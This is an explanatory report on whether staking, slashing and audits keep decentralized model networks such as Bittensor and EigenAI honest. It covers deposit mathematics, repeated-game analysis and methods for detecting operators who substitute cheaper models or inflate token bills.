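# Whether Staking and Slashing Keep Decentralized Model Networks Honest

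## How networks pay strangers for model outputs

A decentralized model network is a group of computers that supplies the outputs of machine-learning models in return for a digital token. The computers' owners need not know or trust one another. Anyone with suitable hardware can join without being hired by a company, using a cryptographic key instead of a name. The network keeps its accounts on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Some networks sell inference, which means running a finished model on a user's input. Others pay people to train models, make forecasts or judge the outputs of other people's models.

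A firm that buys model outputs usually knows its suppliers and can dismiss or sue one who cheats. Those remedies are weak against a participant known only by a cryptographic key, so the designers of open networks use financial incentives instead. Participants lock up tokens (staking), and in some designs they lose them for misconduct (slashing). Scoring rules determine what each participant earns. The designers hope these incentives make honest work the most profitable choice. Game theory gives conditions under which that hope is reasonable, and several years of operation provide some evidence of how people behave when money depends on a score.

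Much of that evidence comes from Bittensor, which Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded in 2019 to apply Bitcoin's machinery to AI (Weiss, *Bittensor, the AI-linked cryptocurrency founded by a former Google engineer*, 2025). Its token, TAO, is capped at 21 million. The network consists of separate markets called subnets, each with its own task, scoring code and token. In March 2026 it had 128 subnets with up to 256 participants each, and all TAO together had a market value of $3.4 billion, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026), a finance paper by a co-owner of a project on the network. The network issues about 3,600 new TAO a day, half the rate before December 2025, and Maymin valued that daily issue at $1.2 million. The price has since fallen. In July 2026 Bittensor equated 983 TAO with $185,000, or about $188 each, which puts the daily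 issue at a little under $700,000.

### From a request to a payment

When a user asks an application built on a subnet to summarize a contract, the application passes the request to a contributor (Bittensor's word is "miner"), whose computer runs a language model and returns the text. Participants called validators score each contributor by examining answers like this one or sending test requests of their own. All of this happens off the blockchain, which stores neither the user's question nor the summary. According to Bittensor's *The network*, an introduction to the system, the chain records who participates, combines the validators' scores and issues tokens accordingly.

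The chain pays contributors at the end of each cycle, which by default lasts 360 blocks of 12 seconds, or 72 minutes. It merges the scores through a formula that gives more weight to validators with more stake, then credits each contributor with a share of the tokens created during the cycle, called emission. Bittensor's *Emissions* gives the example of Targon, one of the larger subnets, which in a 2026 snapshot created one of its own tokens per block for its participants. Of the 360 tokens created per cycle, 147.6 went to contributors, worth about 8.4 TAO at the price in the snapshot. A contributor that loses its place on the subnet before the cycle ends receives nothing for the unfinished part.

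This calculation does not include the user's opinion of the summary. A wrong summary hurts the contributor individually only if a validator notices and lowers the score. Dissatisfied users can leave, and holders of the subnet's token can sell it. Selling can reduce the subnet's share of new TAO, which depends on a moving average of the token's price, but that affects everyone in the subnet, including contributors who did their work properly. Holding individual contributors accountable therefore depends on validators having a reason to score accurately.

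### The participants and their shares

The subnet owner decides what contributors must produce and how validators must score it. According to Bittensor's *Running a subnet*, this mechanism is code that the owner writes and runs off the chain. Opening a subnet costs at least 1,000 TAO under the default settings, which goes into the trading pool for the subnet's own token and is not refunded.

On each subnet, the validator keys with the most stake behind them, up to 128 by default, receive permission to score. Much of that stake can belong to delegators, token holders who place tokens behind a validator and collect part of its income after the validator takes a cut. Delegators add to the validator's voting weight and trust it to do the checking, since they do none themselves.

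A validator's weight on a subnet is the number of that subnet's tokens staked with it, plus 0.18 for every TAO staked with it in a common pool called root. A validator with 2,000 subnet tokens and 50,000 TAO on root has a weight of 2,000 + 9,000 = 11,000. Root stake counts on every subnet, so a validator popular with root delegators can have weight on dozens of subnets that its backers have never looked at. Nearly half of all TAO was staked on root in July 2026, according to Bittensor's *Releases*, a dated list of upgrades.

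Papers on Bittensor up to March 2026 describe a fixed split of each subnet's emission, with 41% going to contributors, 41% to validators and their backers, and 18% to the owner. An upgrade in October 2026 made this split a default that owners can change once a week within limits. Subnets whose owners haven't changed it keep the old split.

| Recipient | Default share | Limits since October 2026 |
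|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 41% | at least 33% |
| Validators and their backers | 41% | at most 50% |
| Subnet owner | 18% | 0 to 33% |

The validators' share is larger than what the network spends on checking, because root stakers first take a portion of it (5.8 of the 41 percentage points in the Targon snapshot) and delegators then take theirs. An owner who wants more careful scoring can raise the validators' share, but the setting doesn't require validators to do more checking for the extra pay.

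### What stake does, and what a cheat can lose

Stake can serve as voting weight, with validators' scores counting in proportion to the tokens behind them, or as a deposit that the holder loses, in whole or in part, for misconduct. A network may use the same tokens for both purposes, but it need not. Bittensor's validators vote with their stake, and a validator whose scores differ from the others' tends to earn less, but the published payment rules include no step for taking the validator's tokens.

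The penalties differ in the same way. Slashing destroys or confiscates tokens that the offender already owns. On Polkadot, a general-purpose blockchain network whose validators confirm transactions, an offending validator loses locked tokens, its backers lose some in proportion to what they staked with it, and the proceeds go to a common account. Under a reform planned for 2026, only the validator's own tokens would remain at risk. An offender who forfeits a reward loses future pay, but its locked tokens are left untouched.

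People loosely use "slashing" for both confiscating a stake and ending payments, so a network with a reputation for slashing cheats may do nothing more than stop paying them. Bittensor works this way. Its chain has no command for banning anyone, and validators who conclude that a contributor is cheating give it no score. The weakness of this penalty is that its size depends on how much the offender still expected to earn, which may be a great deal for a contributor who means to stay for years but is close to nothing for one who planned to leave next week.

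Since July 2026, subnet owners have been able to require a deposit from contributors. Bittensor's *Registration collateral* gives the example of a contributor who pays 10 TAO to join a subnet whose token trades at 1 TAO. The chain spends 2 TAO on subnet tokens from the subnet's trading pool and removes those tokens from supply, so the contributor never gets that part of the fee back. It converts the other 8 TAO into subnet tokens that belong to the contributor but are locked. Each token the contributor then earns unlocks one of them. At half a token per cycle, the whole deposit is unlocked after 16 cycles, or about 19 hours. If validators stop scoring the contributor after four cycles, the contributor stops earning and the remaining six tokens stay locked. Owners can also use the deposit to back a specific promise. In a market for rented graphics processors, for instance, an owner can require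 25 tokens per machine, and validators can cut a supplier's score to zero for withdrawing a machine during a rental.

This falls between slashing and a forfeited reward. The frozen tokens still belong to the contributor, and their value still rises and falls with the market. Nobody else receives them, and they begin to unfreeze if validators change their minds. But a contributor whom validators never score again effectively loses existing wealth, and Bittensor describes the tokens as "economically confiscated". The option is off by default. If a subnet's owner has not switched it on and its validators ask for no voluntary deposit, a contributor risks only the entry fee and future pay.

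### Why a ban does little

The entry fee and the deposit matter so much because contributors are anonymous. Unlike an employee dismissed for fraud, whose record follows them to the next job, a contributor can generate a new key, pay the fee again and return with no history. Losing a reputation therefore costs about as much as registering again. On an idle Bittensor subnet that can be as little as 0.0005 TAO, around nine cents at the July 2026 price, although under the default settings each new registration raises the fee by 26% before it gradually falls again. Bittensor's *The V437 Upgrade* (2026), the release note for the deposit option, gives the example of a contributor who pays 10 TAO to enter, collects about 80 before validators detect the cheating, and starts over under a new key with a profit of 70. Bittensor observes elsewhere that once the fee is gone, such a contributor "has nothing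 left at stake". The same upgrade introduced a record of key changes, which lets validators follow a participant who renames an existing key, but not one who abandons it and registers an unrelated one.

One person can also hold many keys and pose as several participants, either to collect more than one share of the pay or to outvote the others. This is called a Sybil attack. Weighting validators by tokens rather than by keys limits it, since 10,000 tokens spread over ten keys carry no more total weight than 10,000 tokens on one. Contributors, however, don't need a stake to get a place on a subnet. Anyone willing to pay the entry fee several times can occupy several of the 256 places, and only the rising fee and the scores limit this.

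### Low effort, collusion and manipulated scores

Deposits and penalties have to deal with three kinds of failure. The most obvious is low-effort output. A contributor promises a large model but runs a small one, returns a stored answer, or labels data at random, and keeps the money saved. Validators face the same temptation, because they can save money by submitting plausible scores without checking any work.

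Participants collude when they agree to reward each other regardless of the work. *BitTensor* (2021), by Rao, Steeves and colleagues, describes an earlier design of the Bittensor network that had no separate class of validators. Every participant's model scored the others, each score counted in proportion to the scorer's stake, and new stake went to those with the highest totals. The network's developers acknowledged in the abstract that "this form of peer-ranking is not resistant to collusion". The scores came from calculations inside each participant's own model, which the ledger did not hold, so nobody could tell an honest score from a false one. A "cabal" of participants who gave one another high scores would collect new tokens and add nothing of value.

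Rao and colleagues proposed to pay participants much more if the holders of most of the stake trusted them. In their simulation, a cabal that began with 49% of the stake held about 0.01% after 100 rounds. But the simulation gave the other 51% to a single honest bloc, and they claimed protection only against cabals with less than half of the network's weight. No formula on the ledger can determine who holds the stake or whether they are honest.

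A participant can manipulate scoring alone by breaking the link between the score and the quality it was supposed to measure. A validator can report numbers that do not reflect the work, and a contributor can study the scoring code and produce whatever earns points. The contributor who kept 70 TAO in Bittensor's illustration did the latter. The subnet in that example rewards trading signals by their Sortino ratio, which compares returns with downside swings. A strategy that makes small, steady gains while exposed to a rare crash scores very well for months and then loses everything. The validators in the example apply the rule honestly throughout, and the contributor may work hard.

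### What a checker can find out

How well any penalty works depends on whether someone can establish that there was an offense, and this varies with the kind of work.

Validators can check some work by re-execution, which means running the model a contributor claims to have used on the same input and comparing the answers. This is the closest thing to proof that these networks have, but it takes roughly as much computation as the original run, which gives validators a reason to check only a sample or none at all. Re-execution also checks only whether the contributor ran the promised model faithfully, and a faithful run may still produce a bad summary.

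Validators can measure other work against data or a later event. They can test whether a contributor's training update lowers a model's error on examples the contributor has not seen, or wait to see whether a forecast comes true. No one needs to repeat the contributor's computation, and how the contributor got the result hardly matters. The difficulties are choosing a measure, as the trading example shows, and waiting for the outcome, since the contributor may have collected the pay and disappeared by then.

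A third kind of work has no known right answer. Careful people disagree about which of two replies is more helpful or whether a story is good, and a validator can only compare one person's judgment with other people's. Agreement might mean that everyone looked closely, or just as well that nobody did and each person gave the answer they expected from the others. If most participants guess this way, taking away a deposit for disagreement would punish someone who read the story and judged it differently.

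Bittensor lets each subnet's owner choose the task, so one chain can pay for all of these kinds of work. Each validator sends the chain a list of numbers, and the payment formula is the same whether the validator got a number by repeating a computation, using a test set or guessing.

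## How large a deposit must be to deter cheating

A deposit deters cheating if a contributor who cheats would lose more of it, on average, than cheating saves. The simplest calculation covers a single answer and assumes that an audit, usually by re-execution, always detects a cheap substitute and never flags an honest answer.

### One answer

Suppose a user pays for the output of a large model and the contributor can save an amount D by running a small one instead. The network audits a random share c of answers after the contributor has replied. Whenever an audit exposes the small model, the network slashes a fraction a of the contributor's stake S. Cheating gains D for certain and costs a·S with probability c, so honesty pays if

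c·a·S ≥ D

If the network audits 1% of answers and slashes 20% of the stake when it catches cheating, an operator can expect to lose 0.2% of its stake, on average, for each answer it cheats on. The stake must therefore be at least 500 times what the operator saves per answer by cheating. If using a smaller model saves a quarter of a one-cent fee, the minimum stake is $1.25.

Rare audits can work because cheating on a single request saves only a quarter of a cent. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing commercial model services, points out that a provider must cheat on a sizeable share of requests to gain from it, and random checks will eventually sample some of those requests.

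This reasoning fails when one false answer is worth a lot to somebody. EigenAI is an inference service built on EigenLayer, which lets tokens that already secure the Ethereum blockchain also serve as deposits for other services. Its developers want it to settle prediction markets and run trading bots. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens et al., 2026) therefore compares the penalty with the largest possible gain from cheating, which the cheater keeps only if nobody challenges the result. At a 1% chance of a challenge, the penalty has to exceed 99 times the gain, so someone who could make $10,000 from a false ruling would have to risk more than $990,000. If the losing side disputes half of all false rulings, the penalty only has to exceed $10,000.

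The penalty must also be larger when a check covers only part of a computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that splits a model's run into chunks and proves a random few of them correct. In its largest test, on a model with 70 billion parameters, the sample would have a 3 in 161 chance of including any one false chunk. The penalty must then exceed 53.7 times the gain from cheating if the network audits every answer, and 537 times if it audits one in ten.

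A cheater may stand to lose more than the deposit. In the condition that *AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) derives for a market in AI-generated images, a contributor who fails an audit also loses its fee. With the figures above, that lowers the required deposit only from $1.25 to $1.20. Pay that depends on quality can lower it more. *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies* (Barbaccia, Vhaduri and Dibbo, 2026) subtracts what the contributor loses through lower quality scores from what it saves by cheating. If the loss exceeds the saving, no deposit is necessary.

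### Thousands of answers under one deposit

*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that cheating can be profitable even when the one-round condition holds, because contributors answer many requests under the same deposit. For example, with a stake of 500D and one audit per hundred answers, a contributor who always cheats saves about 100D between detections. The first penalty takes 20% of the stake, or 100D, which cancels the saving. But it leaves a stake of 400D, so the second penalty is only 80D, the third 64D and the fourth 51D, while the contributor still saves about 100D each time. The penalties can never total more than 500D.

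To correct the condition, let d be the weight that the contributor gives to the next round, which is mainly the probability that it will still be in the network by then. If it cheats in every round, its expected stake after t rounds is S(1 − c·a)^t, and its expected penalty is c·a times that amount. Summed over all future rounds, with each round weighted by d^t, the savings come to D/(1 − d) and the penalties to c·a·S/(1 − d + d·c·a). Honesty beats constant cheating only if

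c·a·S ≥ D × (1 + d·c·a/(1 − d))

The expression in brackets is the factor by which the stake must exceed the one-round minimum. With 1% audits and 20% slashing it is 1.038 at d = 0.95 and about 3 at d = 0.999. Dividing both sides by c·a makes it easier to see where the extra comes from:

S ≥ D/(c·a) + D·d/(1 − d)

The first term is the minimum deposit for a single round. The second is the present value of what the contributor could save in later rounds, and it doesn't depend on the audit rate. A network that audits ten times as often can cut the deposit by 90% for a contributor who is about to leave, but by less than a third for one who plans to stay.

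| Audit rate | Share of stake slashed | Stake needed, one round | Stake needed, d = 0.95 | Stake needed, d = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 500D | 519D | 1,499D |
| 10% | 20% | 50D | 69D | 1,049D |
| 1% | 100%, then expulsion | 100D | 100D | 100D |

### How much this matters in practice

Shang and colleagues used their model to estimate how much extra income constant cheating would bring in three inference services. At d = 0.95, the estimates were 5.4% to 8.2% for EigenAI, 2.6% to 3.9% for VeriLLM and 1.5% to 2.5% for Sertn. These estimates are not based on observed cheating.

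The figures look too high even on their own assumptions. For Sertn, they assume that audits cover 0.5% of answers, a penalty takes 10% of the stake, and cheating saves 15% to 25% of the fee. Their formula then gives 0.14% to 0.24%, a tenth of the published result. Even the largest saving they consider, 40% of the fee, gives only 1.5% with the settings they call typical of EigenAI (1% of answers audited, 20% of the stake slashed). Those settings may not be firm either, since Alves and colleagues leave EigenAI's audit frequency, slashing fraction and stake requirement to a governance process.

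The estimates also assume that every contributor deposits exactly the one-round minimum. But Shang and colleagues put actual deposits at 1,000 to 10,000 fees, above the roughly 130 fees that their corrected condition requires for a service with the settings assumed for EigenAI. Contributors with deposits that large would have no reason to cheat in this model.

The result depends most on the length of a round. Shang and colleagues set it at one day because the network settles pay and penalties daily, and they estimate d from how often operators leave EigenLayer. (The exit rates they report, 0.5% to 1.5% a day, imply a d of about 0.985 to 0.995, somewhat above the 0.92 to 0.98 they use.) But D is the saving on a single query, so the model describes a contributor who answers one query a day, although Shang and colleagues write of contributors answering 10,000 to a million queries before leaving.

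For a contributor who answers 1,000 queries a day and has a daily d of 0.95, later savings are worth about 19,500D, compared with 19D in the published version. The required stake rises to about 20,000D, which is 40 times the one-round minimum. If cheating saves a quarter of the fee, this stake equals 5,000 fees, in the middle of the range of actual deposits. The gap could be far larger than the paper suggests.

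Treating each query as a round also changes the effect of expulsion. Shang and colleagues concluded that removing contributors whose stake falls below a minimum hardly helps, because a cheater survives for 1,000 to 10,000 rounds. If each round is a day, that is roughly three years or more. But the contributor with 1,000 queries a day faces about ten audits a day, and eleven penalties of 20% bring its stake below a tenth of the original, so it would be expelled in little more than a day. If it started with the one-round minimum of 500D, it would leave with a net gain of about 160 fees, which is less than half a day's profit for an honest contributor whose computing costs 60% of the fee. Expulsion is then a strong deterrent, provided that the contributor can't return cheaply under a new key.

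In the model, the network also pays contributors before auditing them, so a cheater keeps the fee. Shang and colleagues argue that holding back pay would slow the service down, but the network could still give the user the answer at once and delay only the contributor's pay. A network that settles accounts daily could withhold a day's fees from anyone who fails an audit, which would add 1,000 fees to the busy contributor's penalty.

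Networks can also keep the stake from shrinking. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) models a network that bars penalized contributors from working until they refill the deposit. Every later penalty then applies to the full amount, so the gap doesn't arise.

### Penalties that depend on the record

Shang and colleagues propose giving each contributor a suspicion score based on its history and auditing those with higher scores more often. The score rises when a contributor's answers drift from the statistical profile of the promised model, when its response times change, or when it disagrees with others who received the same request.

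The slashed fraction grows as well, in line with the estimated probability that the contributor is a cheater. In their example settings it is 21.5% for a newcomer and 50% for anyone whom an audit has already caught. Finally, the deposit remains exposed for 200 rounds after a request to withdraw it, in steadily falling amounts, so a contributor cannot cheat heavily and leave with the money. (Bittensor's optional deposit for contributors works almost the other way round, since it unlocks as they earn.)

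In simulations, the most profitable steady rate of cheating raised income by 6.2% under the new rules, against 9.4% and 13.6% under two conventional designs. Cheating and then leaving raised it by 9.3%, against 11.8% and 13.5%. The paper's headline claim of a 31% to 54% reduction in profit is based on comparisons with the weaker conventional design. The new rules started from a deliberately low penalty of 10%. With a starting penalty of 20%, steady cheating still raised income by 2.9%, but the gain from cheating and leaving was no longer distinguishable from zero. At 30%, neither strategy was profitable. All of these simulations audited at least 20% of rounds, twenty times the rate that the paper attributes to EigenAI.

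The accompanying proof is less convincing because it holds the stake constant from round to round, a simplification that the paper criticizes in the one-round condition. In one setting, the proof gives 0.23 fees as a sufficient deposit, but cheating once saves 0.25 fees, so a contributor could lose the entire deposit and still profit. The proof also implies that a finite deposit can deter a contributor who expects to stay forever. This can be true only if the network expels cheaters, because otherwise they keep saving by cheating after the deposit is gone and the penalties have stopped. The simulated networks did expel contributors whose stake ran low.

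The scheme also needs a suspicion score that reacts to occasional cheating. Shang and colleagues tested this on models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, an openly available family of language models. In nine pairings, they replaced a varying share of a model's answers with those of a compressed or smaller model. The score rose with the share of replaced answers in every pairing, and it rose fastest when few answers had been replaced. Substitutes that cost less to run, and so save a cheater more money, also raised the score more.

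When a substitute produced all of the smallest model's answers, the signal, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.57 for a compressed version of that model and 0.83 for a model a third of its size. When the substitute produced only a tenth of the answers, the fitted curves give 0.08 and 0.16. Shang and colleagues assumed 0.14 for that share in their simulations. They call their assumption conservative, but for the compressed version it overstates the signal until about half of the answers are fake. A contributor who cheats sparingly with a good substitute would therefore attract less suspicion than the simulations predict.

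### Full slashing and false accusations

If a cheater loses the whole deposit at the first failed audit and the relationship ends, they cannot keep cheating with a reduced stake, so the one-round condition is sufficient. The deposit can also be smaller, since losing all of 100D is the same penalty as losing 20% of 500D. Qazi concludes that a designer should always slash the full deposit and keep the deposit as low as possible, because locked capital costs money. When Shang and colleagues added full slashing to their simulations, the strategies they tested lost 84% to 87% of what an honest contributor earns.

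Audits can be wrong because graphics processors can round intermediate results differently from one run to the next, and small differences sometimes change the text. *Seal, Then Sample* reports a test in which 4 of 20 repeated runs of the same model on the same input gave a different output. Careful engineering can remove most of this variation. Alves and colleagues fixed the hardware and software and found no mismatch in 10,000 runs, although results from two different generations of processor never matched exactly. *TAO* (2025) presents a protocol that tolerates small numerical differences and raised no dispute against honest work in tests on 1,000 inputs. Its developers expect that new hardware or software could still trigger false disputes until someone recalibrates the tolerances.

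*TAO* also gives conditions for setting the penalty when checks can make mistakes. Let e be the probability that an honest answer is penalized, f the probability that a dishonest one is, and D the amount a contributor gains by cheating, before any penalty. The penalty must exceed D/(f − e) to deter cheating, and the fee must cover the cost of computing plus e times the penalty, or honest contributors will leave.

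Suppose a contributor has deposited 5,000 fees, computing an answer costs 0.6 of a fee, the network audits 1% of answers, and audits wrongly fail 1% of the honest answers they check. An honest contributor is then falsely penalized once in 10,000 answers. If the network slashes the whole deposit each time, this costs an average of 0.5 fees per answer. The contributor earns only 0.4 fees per answer after computing costs, so it loses money by being honest. If the network slashes 20% instead, false penalties cost 0.1 fees per answer and the contributor still earns 0.3. A cheater whom audits always recognize still faces an expected penalty of 10 fees per answer, which is 40 times the gain if cheating saves a quarter of a fee. In this example, full slashing would drive out honest contributors and isn't needed to deter cheaters.

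With a deposit of 25 fees, which satisfies the one-round condition under full slashing, the same error rate costs an honest contributor only 0.0025 fees per answer. But at 1,000 answers a day, the network would expel an honest contributor every ten days on average, and it would have to readmit honest contributors without making it easy for cheaters to return.

Each mistake costs more when penalties depend on past failures. In Shang and colleagues' formula, one failed audit sets the estimated probability of cheating to 1, and later clean audits cannot lower it. A single false accusation would leave an honest contributor permanently facing 50% penalties.

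Errors are more common when the work requires judgment. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) simulates auditors who lose tokens whenever their vote differs from the committee's verdict. At the highest penalty tested, an auditor who was right 80% of the time lost about 65 of its 200 tokens over 600 rounds. A narrow range of milder penalties made auditors with 65% to 70% accuracy unprofitable while better ones still made a profit.

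A larger deposit can't make up for an audit that can't distinguish good work from bad. As f approaches e, the required penalty grows without limit. Qazi proves that no combination of deposits and rewards based only on passing or failing audits can deter a form of cheating that fails them no more often than honest work does.

### Buying deterrence with audits or with stake

Under the one-round condition, a network that halves its audit rate has to double the deposit. Shi and colleagues simulated this trade-off, assuming that computing costs about 60% of the fee and that cheating saves about 80% of that cost. If the network audits 10% of answers, the required deposit averages 3.8 times the fee, but it varies considerably because costs vary. In one set of runs at this audit rate, a deposit of three times the fee made honesty more profitable than cheating in about 15% of the sampled cases, and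 a deposit of seven times the fee did so in about 96%.

They also reported that if the network audits fewer than 5% of answers, even a deposit of 15 fees, the largest they tried, fails to reach 99%. They called this region ungovernable, but for average costs, their formula gives a deposit of about 47 fees at a 1% audit rate. That is high but far below what Shang and colleagues report for EigenLayer.

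In a second experiment, 100 simulated contributors learned from experience over 500 rounds whether to work honestly.

| Rules | Share of honest behavior at the end |
|---|---|
| No audits or penalties | 1.2% |
| Stake and 10% audits | 89.1% |
| Stake, 10% audits and reputation | 95.7% |
| Full audits with full slashing | 98.8% |

The simulated contributors continued to choose at random 2% of the time, so no rule could achieve more than about 99%. Full audits came close to that limit at ten times the auditing cost. Reputation, which raised the future pay of contributors with good records, had roughly the same effect as increasing the audit rate from 10% to 14%. The difference between 89% and 99% reflects how slowly people learn about rare penalties. With one audit in ten, a contributor can cheat several times without penalty and conclude that cheating works, even where the deposit satisfies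 the formula.

All of these simulations take for granted that auditors do their job honestly.

### Who can afford the deposit

Weak verification also harms contributors who never cheat, because the network must compensate by requiring a larger deposit. Barbaccia and colleagues note that a larger deposit protects the system but makes it harder for honest participants to join. Contributors need the capital in advance, give up what it could have earned elsewhere and risk being penalized by mistake. In Qazi's model, even the lowest-paid contributors must earn enough to cover these costs, so users or token holders ultimately pay for the deposits.

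A flat deposit weighs most heavily on small contributors, although large ones pose the greater risk to the network. A deposit of 5,000 fees is 500 days of gross income for someone who answers 10 queries a day, but half a day's income for someone who answers 10,000. With a daily d of 0.95, 1% audits, 20% slashing and no expulsion, the repeated-game condition requires a deposit of about 175 fees from the small contributor and nearly 49,000 from the large one. The flat deposit therefore keeps out the small contributor while barely restraining the large one. A deposit proportional to volume would fit the risk better. A large operator could split its business among several keys to look small, but this would help it only if the rule required a smaller deposit per query from small accounts.

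EigenLayer eases the capital problem by letting contributors pledge tokens that already earn a return on Ethereum. The same tokens may then secure several services at once, so a penalty from one service leaves less stake to cover penalties from the others.

Networks can also replace part of the deposit with higher pay for contributors in good standing. Qazi expects inference networks to depend heavily on this, because cheap imitations are so hard to detect that a deposit alone would often have to be unaffordably large. But the premium can be expensive. In one of Qazi's examples, a network verifies physical locations, and the largest permitted deposit supplies half of the necessary deterrent. Pay in good standing therefore has to exceed pay on probation by 10.5 units, although the work itself costs only 10. A contributor on probation would also be tempted to start again under a new key, so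 the network has to make entry costly or start newcomers on low pay, either of which costs honest newcomers money.

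## How a cheaper or altered inference is detected

A network needs evidence of cheating before it can slash a deposit. A contributor who sells inference promises to generate the answer by running a particular model, at a particular numerical precision, on the user's whole request, but the user sees only the resulting text.

### What a contributor can substitute

The simplest way to cheat is to run a smaller model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also considers quantized copies of the right model, which store its numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 and so need less memory and computing. The loss of quality can be tiny. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. A careful cheat can also send only some requests to the substitute, or recognize well-known test questions and use the genuine model or a stored answer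 for those.

A contributor can also relay requests to someone else's service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers of access to commercial models. It found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested three. Of the 24 model offerings it examined, 11 failed a test that identifies models by their characteristic answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

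Finally, a contributor can run the right model but overstate the bill. Services usually charge by the text token, which is a word or piece of a word (unrelated to the tokens on a blockchain). A model may write "Morocco" as one text token, while the provider bills for "Mor", "oc" and "co". Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, compared reported text token counts with the number the model would normally use. Their test caught overbilling within about 70 answers, with at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest provider. But Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, evaded the test by mixing over- and underreporting, and inflated the total by 51%. They attribute this to the auditor's reliance on counts supplied by the provider.

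### Why honest computers disagree

The obvious check is to run the request again and compare the outputs, but rounding differences often lead two computers to produce different text even when both run the agreed model. Computers round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor splits long sums into many parallel parts, and the order in which it combines them can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling.

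These differences are tiny, but a model chooses each text token by comparing scores, so a rounding difference can decide a near tie, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one request produced 80 different answers, although the model always took the highest-scoring token. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to several commercial services under the same rule, and no answer exactly matched the one from their own computer. In ordinary use, models also choose at random among likely tokens, so even identical machines give different answers unless they share a seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices.

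A network can require every computer to calculate in exactly the same way, or it can allow small differences up to a set limit. Exact repetition has become easier. According to *LLM-42* (2026), vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, have adopted calculations whose results do not depend on the other requests in progress.

### Exact repetition in EigenAI

EigenAI, the inference service built on EigenLayer, relies on reproducing outputs exactly. The user's signed request specifies the model, the type of graphics processor, the software versions, the rule for choosing text tokens and the seed. The contributor runs the request with code that always adds numbers in the same order, then encrypts the request and the answer and stores them on a public data network. It also signs a receipt containing a hash of each, a short code that changes if any character of the original changes,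 so it can't later claim to have given a different answer.

The answer stands unless someone objects within a set period. A doubtful user can ask a few randomly chosen verifiers to repeat the run, but this light audit carries no penalty. A formal challenge goes to a committee, whose members decrypt the request inside secure hardware, run it again and compare the two answers byte by byte. If fewer than two thirds of the members find a match, the network slashes the contributor's stake.

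Alves and colleagues found that answers still matched when the number of simultaneous requests varied by 20% or other work ran on the same processor. Faulty memory caused mismatches until the researchers turned on error correction. The exact calculations slowed responses by about 1.8%. Verifiers must also own the same type of processor as the contributor, which restricts who can verify in a network of mixed hardware.

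These tests measured whether honest contributors pass. Alves and colleagues report no trial with a substituted model, but a substitute would fail the comparison if its output differed by even one byte. It would pass if it wrote the same text, unless the receipt also covers the model's internal scores, which the design allows. Karvonen and colleagues found that slightly altered models often choose the same text token as the original more than 95% of the time. If each token matched independently 95% of the time, a five-token answer would be identical in 77% of cases and a 100-token answer in 0.6%.

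This matters for EigenAI because one of its intended uses is ruling on prediction markets, where the answer may be a single word. A user who gets the right word from the wrong model loses little, but the contributor still keeps the saving. If audits expose only 23% of cheated answers, the one-round condition that Shang and colleagues analyze requires more than four times the deposit it would if audits exposed them all.

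Cached and relayed answers also pass if they are identical to what the promised model would have written. EigenAI cannot yet repeat runs in which the model called outside tools, such as a search engine, because its receipts don't record what the tools returned.

### Comparing the model's internal numbers

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tolerates rounding. It compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce each text token. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, produces 4,096 of them per text token. Once every 32 text tokens, the contributor's software picks the 128 largest, which rounding affects least. It then calculates a polynomial that passes through 128 points, each giving an activation's position and value. The contributor sends the polynomial's coefficients, which fit into 258 bytes, along with the answer.

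The validator feeds the finished text through the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it because the processor can work on all the tokens at once. It finds the 128 largest activations in this pass and uses the polynomial to look up the values the contributor recorded at those positions. Computers store these numbers roughly as in scientific notation, with an exponent and leading digits. The validator rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the leading digits are too far apart.

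Honest runs on different processors and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. The method therefore flagged no honest runs and missed no altered ones, but Ong and colleagues had chosen the limits after studying the error statistics from these same experiments, so this is weaker evidence than a test on fresh data would be. In their comparison of methods, recording took the contributor 0.26 milliseconds per text token, and a check took 81 milliseconds.

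TOPLOC only narrowly distinguishes 8-bit from 16-bit calculation, and it may miss light retraining or small changes to the prompt. Ong and colleagues did not test whether it detects compression of the model's working memory, another way to save money. They also warn that a hostile user might search for prompts that magnify rounding errors and make an honest contributor fail the check. Under slashing, that contributor could lose its deposit.

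A more basic weakness is that the activations show only that the promised model has processed the text. A contributor can have a small model write the answer, then run the large model over it once to get valid records. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this saves nothing, since the cheat still has to run the large model, but they also note that reading a finished text is often three to five times as fast as writing one. If the small model costs a tenth as much to run as the large one, the cheat would spend only 30% to 43% of what an honest contributor spends. The cheat can also inflate the bill by splitting "Morocco" into "Mor", "oc" and "co", which the large model can process just as easily.

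Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking how each text token was chosen. Many programs choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. A validator who knows the seed can regenerate the random numbers and measure how far the contributor's token fell below the highest total. Honest contributors' tokens matched the validator's more than 98% of the time, so text from another model stands out. Averaged over 300 tokens, the measure separated 4-bit copies from the originals almost perfectly, with no extra work for the contributor. Milder changes, such as compressing the working memory to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

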